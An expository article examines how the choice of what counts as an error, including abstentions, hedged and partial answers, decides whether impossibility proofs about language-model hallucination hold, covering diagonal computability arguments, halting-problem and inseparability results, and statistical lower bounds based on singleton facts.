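# How the definition of error changes impossibility proofs about language model reliability

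## What can count as an error, and what an impossibility proof needs

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. The models behind today's chatbots answer most questions well, but they sometimes present a plausible falsehood as fact, which is usually called hallucination. Since about 2024, computer scientists have proved several theorems showing that language models cannot avoid errors, in some cases whatever the model's design and however good its training data. Each theorem depends on a choice of which outputs count as errors. This choice matters because a model can respond to a question in ways that are neither right nor wrong.

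A language model asked for the birthday of a little-known woman born on 12 October might reply "12 October", "3 July", "I don't know", "probably in March" or "in the autumn". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case of this kind. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

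A grader can mark "12 October" right and "3 July" wrong without much thought. The other replies need a decision.

"I don't know" is an abstention, an explicit output that gives no answer. It contains nothing false about the birthday, but it leaves the person who asked without the date. An examiner who gives marks only for the right date will score it the same as a wrong date such as "3 July". But the difference matters a good deal to someone who wants to print the date on an invitation.

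"Probably in March" is a hedged answer, meaning one that expresses doubt in words or as a probability. The guess is wrong, but the statement may not be. A speaker who is right seven times in ten when saying "probably" has used the word properly, and March may be one of the other three. A grader can't tell from a single reply whether the speaker is that reliable. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) would not count abstentions or low-confidence answers as hallucinations, reasoning that an openly doubtful reply gives the reader a cue to check it.

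"In the autumn" is a partial answer, one that gives less information than was asked for because it is vaguer, shorter or a set of possibilities. It is true, but so is "on some day of the year", and a grader who accepts true but vague answers has to specify how vague an answer can be.

### Why "hallucination" is hard to define

Researchers have not settled these questions. Kim and colleagues audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35 percent defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so.

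Errors are hard to classify even in tasks much simpler than open conversation. *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) considers a program that has to put three facts into a sentence: x is a restaurant, the food is Italian, and the price is low. The paper applies three published schemes for classifying errors to the same outputs. Dušek and Kasner's scheme has two categories: hallucination, when the output does not follow from the input, and omission, when the input does not follow from the output. It therefore assigns both categories to "x is a veggie restaurant", which the input leaves open, and to "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant", which the input contradicts. A scheme by Ji and colleagues separates those two sentences, but it groups the first with "an affordable veggie Italian restaurant", which keeps every given fact and adds one. It also has no category for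 "x is an Italian restaurant", which only leaves out the price.

Van Deemter's repair is to check logical consequence in both directions. An output is too weak if it follows from the input but the input does not follow from it, and too strong in the reverse case. For example, "in the autumn" is too weak if the input gives the full date. If neither follows from the other, the two are either independent or contradictory. This check still needs an input to compare against, and a chatbot answering an open question has no such input. The grader must then judge whether the reply is true of the world and informative enough for its purpose, and van Deemter thinks it optimistic to suppose that anyone can always do this objectively.

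Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, objects to any yes-or-no label for hallucination because some errors do more harm than others. In a summary of a medical consultation, for example, falsely stating that the patient is vomiting is worse than falsely stating that the patient's wife is. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) makes the label depend on a stated reference world, the inputs available to the model, and a rule for resolving conflicts between sources.

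Theorists mostly avoid the question of what counts as an error. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, say they analyse an abstract set of errors to avoid "definitional tangles". This is reasonable in mathematics. The theorem holds for any set that meets its conditions, but what belongs in the set is still open to dispute.

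### Acceptable sets and rates of error

The acceptable set for a question is the set of outputs that a proof or benchmark doesn't count as errors. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, write it as a function F that maps a question s to a set of strings F(s). A system h errs on s when its output h(s) is outside F(s). They require F(s) to contain at least one string, since otherwise every system would trivially err on s. That string can be an indirect answer. For example, if the question is "Is the continuum hypothesis true?", they would accept the reply that the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor disprove it.

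For the birthday, the narrowest acceptable set is {12 October}. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses sets of this kind, in which each input has one correct output and any other output counts as hallucination. In their 2025 model of arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues use {12 October, "I don't know"}, which leaves 364 wrong dates as possible errors. A more generous grader could add "in the autumn". The woman and the systems are the same under all three sets.

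Rates bring in a further choice, the denominator. Suppose that a system faces N questions, gives definite answers to D of them, and gets W of those answers wrong. Then

- coverage = D / N
- error rate per question = W / N
- error rate per answer = W / D, which the literature calls selective risk

and the error rate per question is coverage times the error rate per answer. A system can therefore lower its error rate per question either by being right more often when it answers or by answering less. What Suzuki and colleagues call the hallucination probability, the chance that a randomly drawn question gets an output outside the acceptable set, equals the error rate per question if the acceptable set admits every output other than a wrong definite answer. If abstentions lie outside the set, the same formula counts them as errors too.

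A system's error count depends heavily on what counts as an error. Suppose two systems are asked 100 questions. System A gives 100 definite answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. System B gives 50 definite answers, 38 right and 12 wrong, along with 30 partial answers that are all true, and abstains on the remaining 20.

| What counts as an error, and out of what | System A | System B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
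| Anything but the exact answer, out of all questions | 20% | 62% | A |
| False answers only, out of all questions | 20% | 12% | B |
| False answers only, out of definite answers | 20% | 24% | A |
| False answers only, out of definite and partial answers | 20% | 15% | B |

B makes fewer false statements than A, but its definite answers are less reliable. Which system is better depends on the use, and benchmarks differ in how they score abstentions.

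### The common form of an impossibility proof

A system that replies "I don't know" to every question has zero coverage and a zero error rate per question. Its error rate per answer is undefined because it gives no answers. It needs no training data and hardly any computing power, so it belongs to almost any class of systems that a theorist might study. If the acceptable set contains "I don't know" for every question, this system is a counterexample to any theorem of the form "all systems in the class make errors".

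An impossibility proof about language models therefore needs four parts: a class of systems, a set of acceptable outputs, a requirement besides avoiding errors, and a conclusion. Together, they state that every system in the class that meets the requirement produces outputs outside the acceptable set, to a specified extent. The requirement has to exclude the system that always abstains.

A theorist can impose a forced answer, the condition that a system must answer every question definitely, by excluding "I don't know" from the acceptable set. A system that always abstains then fails on every question. The computability proofs by Xu and colleagues require an exact answer in this way. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result concerns only "useful" models and that a model that never answers never hallucinates. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World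 Assumption*, objects that "I don't know" differs from the correct output but should not count as wrong for that reason alone.

The other way is to leave abstention in the acceptable set and add a requirement that constant abstention cannot meet. Kalai and colleagues require the model to fit the distribution of its training text, which a model that always outputs the same sentence does badly. This requirement also rules out a model that recites random passages from an error-free training text, which would likewise make no errors. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, counts only incorrect definite answers as errors and requires the system to answer every question in a specified set. Other proofs require variety in the outputs. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) combines truthful reporting with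 other requirements, including that every relevant source of knowledge contribute to the answer. Silence would presumably violate that requirement.

These demands reflect a reasonable wish for answers. Even Bowen Xu, despite his objection, does not want constant abstention. He thinks a system that has learned that 1+1=2 and that x\*2=x+x should not reply "I don't know" when someone asks for 1\*2. The dispute is over how much answering, and what kind, a proof may fairly require. A reader who rejects the second demand has no reason to accept the conclusion.

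Each theorem can also be stated in reverse. If any system that meets the demand must err, then any system that does not err must fail the demand. Kalai and colleagues draw this consequence from their own bound: a model that makes no errors cannot match its training text in the required sense. Their example of such a model combines a database of stored questions and answers with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. So OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, can deny that hallucinations are inevitable, on the ground that models can abstain when uncertain, while Xu and colleagues affirm that they are. The two sides place different requirements on the model. They also differ in how the correct answers are set. Xu and colleagues choose them to make the models under study fail, whereas the answers to arithmetic questions do not depend on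 the calculator.

### An error somewhere, infinitely many errors, and a rate of error

The conclusions of these proofs differ in strength, though popular accounts often fail to distinguish them. The weakest is that at least one error exists. Xu and colleagues first prove that, for any list of models a program could enumerate, there is a set of correct answers such that every model in the list gets at least one wrong. To answer the objection that one error might be negligible, they then prove that the errors occur on infinitely many inputs.

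Proving that a system is wrong on infinitely many questions does not show that it is wrong often. Suzuki and colleagues explain this with an example along these lines. Suppose the possible questions are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and users ask question i with probability 1/2^i. If a system is wrong on every question after the tenth, it is wrong on infinitely many questions, but the probability that a user asks one of them is only 1/1,024. Such a result therefore does not establish that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional", contrary to the claim in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

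Suzuki and colleagues prove this point. For any acceptable sets and any probability distribution over questions, given enough correct training examples drawn from that distribution, some training method brings the hallucination probability below any chosen level, with probability as close to 1 as one likes. The method in their proof stores the training pairs and returns an empty string for any other question. The amount of data it needs grows exponentially with question length, and they do not recommend using it. The theorem is therefore poor evidence that real models rarely err, but it does show that proving a model makes infinitely many errors does not set a lower bound on its error rate. Bowen Xu objects more bluntly that real systems take inputs of limited length and so have only finitely many inputs to get wrong.

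A conclusion about rates sets a minimum share of outputs that will be errors. It implies that an error exists, as Das and Srivastava (2026) note in *Innovation* about one such result, but it does not imply errors on many different inputs. If a system fails on only one question, and that question makes up 5 percent of what people ask, its error rate per question is 5 percent. A rate therefore means little until someone specifies where the questions come from.

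A system that produces an endless stream of text can also make infinitely many errors and still have an error rate of zero. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, study an algorithm that sees valid strings one at a time and must keep producing new valid ones. They define its hallucination rate as the share of steps with an invalid output, in the limit of a long run. If the errors fall on steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, they make up 1 percent of the first 10,000 steps and 0.1 percent of the first million, so the rate in the limit is zero even though the errors never stop. Panigrahi and colleagues proved that for some families of possible target languages, an algorithm can hold the rate at zero although no algorithm can stop making errors altogether. An algorithm that repeats a few valid strings often enough has a low error rate per step even if most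 of the distinct strings it produces are invalid, so they also analyse algorithms that may not repeat themselves.

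## Proofs from computability

Computability theory studies what programs can calculate when time and memory are unlimited. In 1936 Alan Turing proved one of its founding results, that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. The theory's limits do not depend on a program's speed, size or design, so they hold for any language model that runs on a computer, whatever its training data.

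### The diagonal construction

Xu and colleagues treat a language model as a program that accepts any string of text, always stops, and outputs a string. A function f, which they call the ground truth, gives the one correct output f(s) for every input s. Training on pairs (s, f(s)) takes the model through a series of states: untrained, trained on one pair, trained on two, and so on, with no limit on the number of pairs. The model hallucinates with respect to f if, in every state, it outputs something other than f(s) for at least one input s.

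Under this definition, a model that errs a thousand times during training and then reaches a state that reproduces f everywhere does not hallucinate. But any output that differs from f(s) counts as an error, whether it is a falsehood, a true answer in different words or "I don't know".

The proof lists every state of every model under study as h0, h1, h2 and so on, and every possible input as s0, s1, s2 and so on. It then builds an f that disagrees with h0 on s0, with h1 on s1, and so on down the diagonal of a table. Here is a small case in which the questions ask for colours:

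| | s0 | s1 | s2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h0 | **red** | red | green |
| h1 | blue | **blue** | red |
| h2 | I don't know | I don't know | **I don't know** |
| f | blue | red | green |

Each value of f differs from the bold entry in its column. State h0 is right about s1 and s2 but wrong about s0. State h2 abstains every time, which counts as three errors under the definition.

The numbering keeps the construction from being circular, even though the models train on f and f depends on the models. State number k has trained on at most the first k pairs, so f(s_k) has not yet been chosen when that state is complete. To get infinitely many errors, Xu and colleagues make f(s_i) differ from the outputs of states h0 to h_i on s_i. State k is then wrong on s_k and on every later input.

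For f to be computable, a program must be able to produce the list of models. Xu and colleagues note that today's models fit on such a list, because their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. But no program can list all programs that always stop. If one could, f would itself be a program that always stops, so it would be on the list and its output would have to differ from its own output. Xu and colleagues therefore take arbitrary computable models one at a time and construct a separate f for each. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* wrongly treats the list of all computable models as computable. Suzuki and colleagues obtain a single truth against which every model makes errors, but no program can compute that truth, because such a program would be a language model that made no errors.

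So the theorem for computable truths shows that a model errs on a truth constructed to contradict its outputs. For every f in the construction, the program that computes f makes no errors. Xu and colleagues also prove a positive result, adapted from older learning theory. Given any list of computable truths that a program can produce, some model can learn each truth on the list without error from a finite set of examples. The classic method is to go through the list and adopt the first function that fits all the examples so far. Every wrong candidate before f disagrees with f on some input, and an example with that input eliminates it.

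Bowen Xu objects to calling the diagonal errors hallucinations, using the example of an adversarial tester. The tester asks for 1+1, gets "2", declares that the answer is 3 and trains the model accordingly. When the model answers "3", the tester declares that the answer is 4. Eventually the model replies "I don't know", and the tester marks that wrong too. The parallel is imperfect, because the tester keeps changing the answer to one question, while f gives each question a single fixed answer. But in both cases someone chooses the right answer by looking at what the model will say, and it is hard to see such an error as a defect in the model.

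### If "I don't know" is acceptable

Suppose the acceptable set for each question s is {f(s), "I don't know"}. State h2 in the table then makes no errors, whatever f is. The theorem is false under this definition of error, because a program that always outputs "I don't know" is a counterexample.

Xu and colleagues exclude this program by restricting their conclusion to "useful" models, but a model counts as useful however many questions it refuses, as long as it eventually answers one outside its training data. The diagonal construction can then apply to that answer.

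This part of the result still holds under the new definition. Suppose a system has trained on finitely many pairs and gives the definite answer a to a question s that was not among them. Some function f agrees with every training pair but gives s a different answer, so the system is wrong under that f. This argument doesn't use computability. It relies only on the fact that if f could be any function, the answers to some questions place no constraint on the answer to another. A system that must be right under every possible f can therefore only repeat answers from its training data. If the set of possible functions is restricted, the system can also answer any question on which all the functions that fit the data agree. Learning theorists have studied this rule in detail.

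The result about infinitely many errors changes in a similar way. Let f(s_i) differ from the outputs of h0 to h_i, as before, and also from "I don't know". From s_k onwards, every definite answer that state k gives is wrong and every abstention is acceptable. A state therefore makes infinitely many errors if and only if it gives infinitely many definite answers. The theorem no longer guarantees a minimum number of errors, because that number now depends on how much the system answers.

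Xu and colleagues' experiments do not always use the strict definition. In one test, they showed five models examples of an ordering of strings, a disguised version of the ordinary order of binary numbers, and asked whether the relation held between other pairs. When at least one string in a pair was missing from the examples, they counted "unknown" for all the statements as a success. The matching theorem builds an ordering step by step, with one rule for when the model answers "yes" and another for when it answers "no", but no rule for "unknown". All five models still failed the test. Some replied "unknown" about a pair in one order but "true" about the same pair reversed.

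In another test, models had to list every string of a given length made from the letters a and b. A model passed only if its list was complete and contained nothing else, so a list with 127 of the 128 strings of length seven would fail although every item on it was correct. None of the models passed at length seven. Xu and colleagues present this as consistent with their theory, because the number of strings doubles with each added letter and a polynomial-time program eventually can't list them all. But the full answer at length seven is only 896 characters, well within what the models could output, so the failures must have another cause. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

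Bowen Xu gives a more general reason for rejecting the idea of a single correct output. Many sentences can express the same meaning, and one sentence can have several meanings, so a reply can differ from f(s) without being false, with "I don't know" as his extreme case. He adds that a model can state that it cannot solve a problem that has no solution or is too hard to compute.

Yet he also concludes that hallucination is inevitable, for a different reason. He distinguishes false memorisation, in which a model contradicts facts in its training data, from false generalisation, in which it wrongly extends past patterns to a new case. Developers can in principle correct the first by adjusting the model to fit a finite set of facts. He considers the second inevitable under what he calls the open-world assumption, that an intelligent system faces unlimited time, space and tasks, and that the future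 need not resemble the past. His example is Bertrand Russell's turkey, which is fed every day and expects to be fed again on the day it is slaughtered. He argues that training a second model to detect false answers would not solve the problem, because the detector must also generalise to cases it has never seen.

The argument supports the claim that experience can't guarantee a right answer to a new question. What survived of the diagonal theorem is similar, though that theorem used a table where this argument uses the history of philosophy. The claim that error is inevitable is stronger, since an answer without a guarantee may still be right. That claim also assumes that the system generalises, which Bowen Xu requires of any intelligent machine.

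### Truths that do not depend on the model

The objection that the correct answers are tailored to the model does not apply to the halting problem. Whether a program stops doesn't depend on which language model someone asks, and no program can answer that question correctly in every case.

Shi, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, use the halting problem to prove that a model must fail on infinitely many inputs. Suppose a model could say whether a program halts, and was right with probability above one half for all but finitely many programs. A table could then supply the correct answers for the exceptions, and the model's more probable answer would be correct for every other program. Together, the table and the model would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

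The proof depends on how Shi and colleagues treat refusals. They write that a model facing the halting problem must "guess or refuse", and they count both as leading to hallucination. Their measure penalises any shortfall in the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, and that probability is zero if the model always says "I don't know". If abstention is acceptable, the proof does not rule out a system that always abstains.

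In their version of the diagonal argument, the acceptable set for the input assigned to a given model contains every string except the model's most likely output. If that output is "I don't know", the construction has to exclude it. The construction therefore fails for this model if "I don't know" must always be acceptable, however many other strings the set excludes. So an acceptable set that excludes only one string can support an impossibility proof, while a set of just two strings can support none if one of them is always "I don't know".

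Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024), in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, use the broadest definition of error. They argue that every stage of a model's work, from collecting training data to checking facts, has some chance of producing a hallucination. In their first proof, a model states that some true facts are missing from its training data. If the statement is false, it is a hallucination. If it is true, nothing in the training data can verify it, and they count unverifiable outputs as hallucinations too. The statement is surely true of any real model, so the proof works only if a true statement can be a hallucination, which the usual definition, a plausible falsehood, rules out.

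Their next proof concerns finding a fact in a large body of text. They argue that a program able to decide whether another program accepts only a given string could also decide whether that other program accepts the string at all, which is known to be impossible. This step fails as written, because a program may accept the string along with others. The standard repair is to first modify the program so that it rejects every other string. The repaired result rules out a checker that gives a correct verdict on every possible program. It doesn't imply that any particular language model retrieves the wrong fact, or that a checker that sometimes abstains must err.

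### How much data makes errors rare

A language model can err on infinitely many questions and still have a tiny total probability of error. Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough training data makes this probability arbitrarily small. They make assumptions about the data, but none about grammar, meaning or the computability of the truth.

- The training questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the questions that users will ask.
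- Every training answer is acceptable. Suzuki and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and say that the argument essentially still works if the most frequent answer to each question is acceptable.
- To say in advance how much data is enough, someone must know roughly how long the questions are. Formally, this is a lower bound, for each length n, on the probability that a question has at most n characters.

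Without the third assumption, the theorem still guarantees that some amount of data suffices for any given distribution, but nobody can know the amount in advance. Suzuki and colleagues show that this weakness is unavoidable. For any training method and any amount of data fixed in advance, some truth and some distribution of questions give a hallucination probability of at least 1/4, with probability at least 1/3 over the choice of training data. These cases spread the questions over far more strings than the training data can contain.

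The main theorem gives no figure for the data needed, but the appendix does. Suppose that questions use 27 characters (the letters and a space) and that 99 percent of them are at most 20 characters long, about enough for "What is language?". The formula then requires roughly 10^34 training pairs to bring the hallucination probability below 2 percent with 98 percent confidence. The method has to be trained on nearly every short string because it learns nothing about one question from the answer to another. Suzuki and colleagues also argue that no better method can avoid exponential growth in the worst case unless it assumes something about the structure of language.

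They stress that real models may need much less data because language is highly structured. But the theorem gives no estimate of how much less, so it can't show that errors are negligible for any existing model. It does rebut the claim that diagonal arguments explain the errors people see. If a model errs often, the cause is its data or its training method, both of which could in principle be better.

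The definition of error changes what this theorem means. For any question outside its training data, the memorising method in the proof returns an empty string. Suzuki and colleagues allow the truth to be anything, so in the worst case the empty string is an error, and their theorem holds even then. If the grader instead accepts the empty string as an abstention, the memoriser makes no errors, whether it has seen ten pairs or 10^34. Extra data then increases only coverage, and the theorem becomes a statement that coverage can approach 100 percent with no wrong answers.

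### A limit on coverage

Imamura also allows a system to abstain from answering a yes-or-no question, and asks how large a set of such questions an error-free system can be guaranteed to answer.

The simplest case uses programs that run on their own code, which is possible because a program's code is text that it can take as input. Let A be the set of programs that output 0 when they run on their own code, and let B be the set that output 1. The question about a program p is "Does p output 0 when it runs on its own code?" The right answer is Yes for every program in A and No for every program in B. The system may abstain on the many programs in neither set, which output something else or never stop.

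Suppose that a system F always halts, outputs Yes for every program in A and outputs No for every program in B. Then we can write a program g that takes a program p, gives F the question about p as input, and returns 1 if F outputs Yes and 0 otherwise. Because F always halts, so does g. The next step is to run g on its own code.

- If F answers Yes about g, then g returns 1. That puts g in B, where F was supposed to answer No.
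- If F answers No or abstains, then g returns 0. That puts g in A, where F was supposed to answer Yes.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no such F exists. Mathematicians call A and B computably inseparable, which means that no program that always halts can distinguish members of A from members of B, even if any answer is allowed for inputs outside both sets.

Suppose a system always halts and never gives a wrong answer. It can't answer Yes about its own g, because g would then return 1 and Yes would be false, and it can't answer No, because g would then return 0 and No would be false. So it abstains, and g returns 0. The right answer is therefore Yes, which anyone could find by running g and waiting. The developers could add this answer by hand, but the amended system would have its own g. No finite number of additions is enough, because if a system missed only finitely many members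 of A and B, adding a table of their answers would turn it into F, which is impossible. An error-free system that always halts must therefore abstain on infinitely many questions that have definite, discoverable answers.

Imamura proves the general form of this trade-off for any inseparable pair and describes it as an immediate consequence of classical results. The note adds the link to abstention. Undecidability means that a system that must always answer will get some answers wrong, while one that may abstain will leave some settled questions unanswered.

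Suzuki and colleagues' point about probability also applies here. There are infinitely many unanswered questions, but they may make up a tiny share of what people ask, and few users ask a chatbot about programs that contain the chatbot's own code. The theorem rules out complete coverage of A and B, but it sets no limit below 100 percent on the share of users' questions that can be covered.

### Silence without end

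The proof relied on F always halting. Without that condition, sorting A from B is easy. A system can answer the question about p by running p on its own code, then answering Yes if p outputs 0 and No if p outputs anything else. The system never gives a wrong answer and answers every question about a program in A or B, but it runs forever when p does.

Program g no longer forces an error. If the system F simulates g on g's own code, g calls F on g, which starts another simulation, and so on without end. Neither F nor g ever outputs anything, so g is in neither A nor B, and F is not required to give an answer about it.

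Whether the limit on coverage holds in this case therefore depends on whether endless silence counts as abstention. Imamura distinguishes the two because abstention is an output that the user can observe. A user who reads "I don't know" can look elsewhere. Without any output, the user can't tell whether the model will never answer or just needs another minute.

With a time limit, the system can abstain instead of running forever. It runs p for M minutes and outputs "I don't know" if p has not finished, so it always halts and still never errs. Each question about A and B is answered once M is large enough, but no single M is enough for all of them.

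*On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) finds the same pattern in ordinary arithmetic. In one of its examples, a patient receives two treatments at different dosage rates and needs a fixed total dose in the shortest time. The solution is to use only the faster treatment, or any mixture if the rates are equal. But one number has many descriptions, including programs that calculate its digits one by one. A system that compares two such numbers digit by digit will eventually find any difference, but it will never stop searching if the numbers are equal.

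Bastounis and colleagues prove that if each problem has just one description, some system answers every problem correctly. A system that must answer every equivalent description of each problem will be wrong infinitely often. A system that may abstain can avoid all errors, but it needs a limit M on its computing time. Within that limit, it either gives a correct answer with a proof or outputs "I don't know". If a problem has a single solution, the system will find it when M is large enough. They show that no system can achieve this coverage without such a limit. An error-free system has to stop trying at some point because it cannot determine in advance which questions it cannot answer.

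Bastounis and colleagues also show that a question only about 3,300 characters longer than a system's own program can defeat a system that always answers, if the program is written in MATLAB. A language model's program includes billions of learned numbers, so a question of that length is far longer than anything a person would type, although they say that shorter failures exist too. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) borrows their idea of abstention as a goal for benchmarks but does not apply the theorem directly to language models, because it does not claim that current models have the consistency that the theorem assumes.

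In some domains, coverage stays limited even when a system is allowed to run forever. Imamura shows this for more complicated pairs of sets, which a program could list only with the help of an oracle, an imaginary device that solves the halting problem. Suppose an ordinary system, allowed to run forever, answered correctly on both sets in such a pair. With the oracle, one could detect each endless run in advance and output "I don't know" instead. The modified system would always halt and would separate the two sets using only the oracle, which is impossible for some pairs.

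### Provable and refutable sentences

The obstruction that arises for questions about programs that read their own code also appears in ordinary mathematics. In a consistent formal theory such as Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers with addition and multiplication, some sentences are provable from the axioms. Others are refutable, meaning that their negations are provable. Imamura points out that the provable and refutable sentences are computably inseparable, so no system that always halts can answer Yes to every provable sentence and No to every refutable one.

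This follows from the case of A and B. Peano arithmetic can prove the result of any calculation that finishes. If a program p outputs 0 on its own code, the sentence "p outputs 0 on its own code" is provable, and if p outputs 1, that sentence is refutable. A system that sorted provable sentences from refutable ones would also sort A from B.

Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which Banerjee and colleagues cite in support of inevitable hallucination, concerns a different group of sentences, those that the axioms neither prove nor refute. A system that may abstain can output "I don't know" for these. The difficulty is with sentences that the axioms do settle. Given unlimited time, a system can find a proof of any such sentence or of its negation by going through all possible proofs in order. But no program can calculate from the sentence how long the search will take. A system that stops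 early will therefore miss some theorems, and one that continues until it finds a proof will search forever when the axioms don't settle the sentence.

Some other areas of mathematics don't have this obstruction. An algorithm can decide every sentence in Presburger arithmetic, which covers whole numbers with addition but not multiplication. An algorithm can also decide every sentence in the first-order theory of real closed fields, which covers the elementary algebra of the real numbers. In these theories, a system can in principle answer every question, always halt and never be wrong. Imamura adds that this is not evidence that a deployed language model will do so.

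Time can still be an obstacle. Xu and colleagues list Presburger arithmetic among the problems on which current models must hallucinate, because deciding a sentence of length n can take 2^(2^(cn)) steps, for some constant c, and the models they consider take far fewer. This conclusion again assumes that the model must answer. If it may abstain, it can answer the sentences it has time to decide and output "I don't know" for the rest.

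## Lower bounds for models that match their training text

A very simple program could answer any question about birthdays from a list of names and dates, so computability has little to do with chatbots' mistakes about them. Chatbots make these mistakes because their training text leaves out many birthdays. Statisticians can estimate how much a sample leaves out, and several theorems use that estimate to derive a minimum error rate, which the diagonal proofs could not supply.

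The theorems concern a model at the end of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The pretrained model assigns a probability to every possible text and writes by drawing from those probabilities. In later stages, called post-training, developers change its behavior, for instance by rewarding replies that people prefer.

### Facts that appear only once

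In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) study a model that generates documents rather than answering questions. Each document states at most one fact. The facts are arbitrary, meaning that no one could infer one from the others. Their example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Every training document is true, and any false statement of the same kind counts as a hallucination.

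Alan Turing found a simple way to estimate how often a new document will state a fact that the training documents don't contain, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If we remove one document from the collection, its fact will be missing from the rest only if it appeared exactly once. The share of documents whose fact appears exactly once therefore estimates the chance that the next document states a new fact. If four of ten documents give Einstein's birthday, three give Marie Curie's, and the other three each give the birthday of someone no other document mentions, the estimate is 3/10. Kalai and Vempala call this share the monofact rate.

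Their bound also involves calibration to the training text, which means that a model produces kinds of output about as often as its training text does. To make this exact, they group together all the statements to which the model gives the same probability. The model is calibrated if each group, taken as a whole, is as common in the text as in the model's output. So if 30 percent of new documents state unseen facts, a calibrated model must spend about 30 percent of its output, or more, on statements that it never saw. It can't tell which of those are true, and nearly all are false, because for every lunch that Wilkins ate there are thousands that she didn't. The result is

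hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − small terms

where the small terms fade as the training set grows and as falsehoods outnumber facts. Nobody can improve this bound by much. A model that recites known facts 70 percent of the time, and makes up a random unseen statement the other 30 percent, is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates at most 30 percent of the time.

The acceptable set includes documents that state no facts. A model that produced only such documents would never hallucinate, but it would be so badly calibrated that the lower bound on its hallucination rate would be no higher than zero. Kalai and Vempala therefore warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable. Their setting doesn't include questions, though, so it can't represent a model that answers "I don't know" when a user asks for a date.

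The monofact rate differs between kinds of fact. If half of all reports about lunches appear only once, a calibrated model should make up about half of the lunches it describes. Titles of books and articles appear on publishers' sites, in CVs and in other people's references, so few appear only once. The bound therefore does not predict that a model will invent them, yet invented references were among the most notorious errors of early chatbots. Kalai and Vempala suggest a different cause, that the models lacked the capacity to store so many titles.

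### From judging text to producing it

Kalai and colleagues extended the bound to questions and abstentions in a 2025 preprint and then in *Nature* in 2026. Their proof links producing valid text to judging whether a given text is valid, a task that sounds easier.

1. Divide all plausible texts into a valid set V and an error set E. The training text comes entirely from V. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that it gives to texts in E.
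2. Set an is-it-valid test. Toss a fair coin. On heads, draw a text from the same source as the training text, and on tails, pick a text from E with every error equally likely. A classifier must decide which set the text came from.
3. Use the language model as the classifier. It accepts a text as valid if the model gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and otherwise rejects it. Call its share of wrong verdicts err_iiv.
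4. Let δ be the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted texts and the total that the training source gives to the same texts.

Then, for any model whatever,

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof handles the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. When the classifier accepts an error, that error has a probability above 1/|E| under the model but only 1/(2|E|) in the test. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

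Now suppose the classifier rejects valid texts that make up a share m of the training source. These add m/2 to err_iiv. By the definition of δ, the model gives all rejected texts together a probability of at least m − δ. At most |V| of these texts are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of the total. The remainder, at least m − δ − |V|/|E|, falls on errors.

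For example, if each text states the birthday of one of 1,000 people, there are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. The training source produces the true statements equally often, and the model's training text includes the true statements for 800 of the people. The model gives each of those 800 statements a probability of 1/1,000. It spreads the remaining 20 percent evenly over the 73,000 possible statements about the other 200 people, so each gets 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000. The classifier rejects all 73,000, including 200 true ones, so it is wrong in 10 percent of tests. The model and the source both put 80 percent of their probability on the accepted texts, so δ is zero. The bound is 19.7 percent, and the model's actual error rate is 19.9 percent.

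If the model outputs only the 800 birthdays it has learned, it makes no errors. The accepted texts then have all of the model's probability but only 80 percent of the source's, so δ is 0.2 and the bound becomes negative.

A small δ is a weak requirement because δ compares only two totals. A model that gives all 365,000 statements the same probability also has a δ of zero, yet nearly everything it produces is false. The bound is also useless when valid answers far outnumber errors. If the task is to name a day that is not a certain woman's birthday, 364 answers are valid and one is an error, so |V|/|E| is 364.

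This theorem holds for any division of texts into valid ones and errors. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues note that it also applies to the definition of a hallucination as a statement with no basis in the training data, because a false statement has no basis in training data that are entirely true.

### A bound that allows "I don't know"

For questions, each text is a question paired with a reply, and the same argument holds. Kalai and colleagues then apply it to arbitrary facts. Each question has one right answer, picked at random from a list such as the 365 days of the year. Each reply in the training text either gives the right answer or abstains. Both count as valid, so a question about a birthday has 364 possible errors.

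In place of the monofact rate, they use the singleton rate, sr. A question is a singleton if the training text answers it exactly once, ignoring any abstentions, and sr is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

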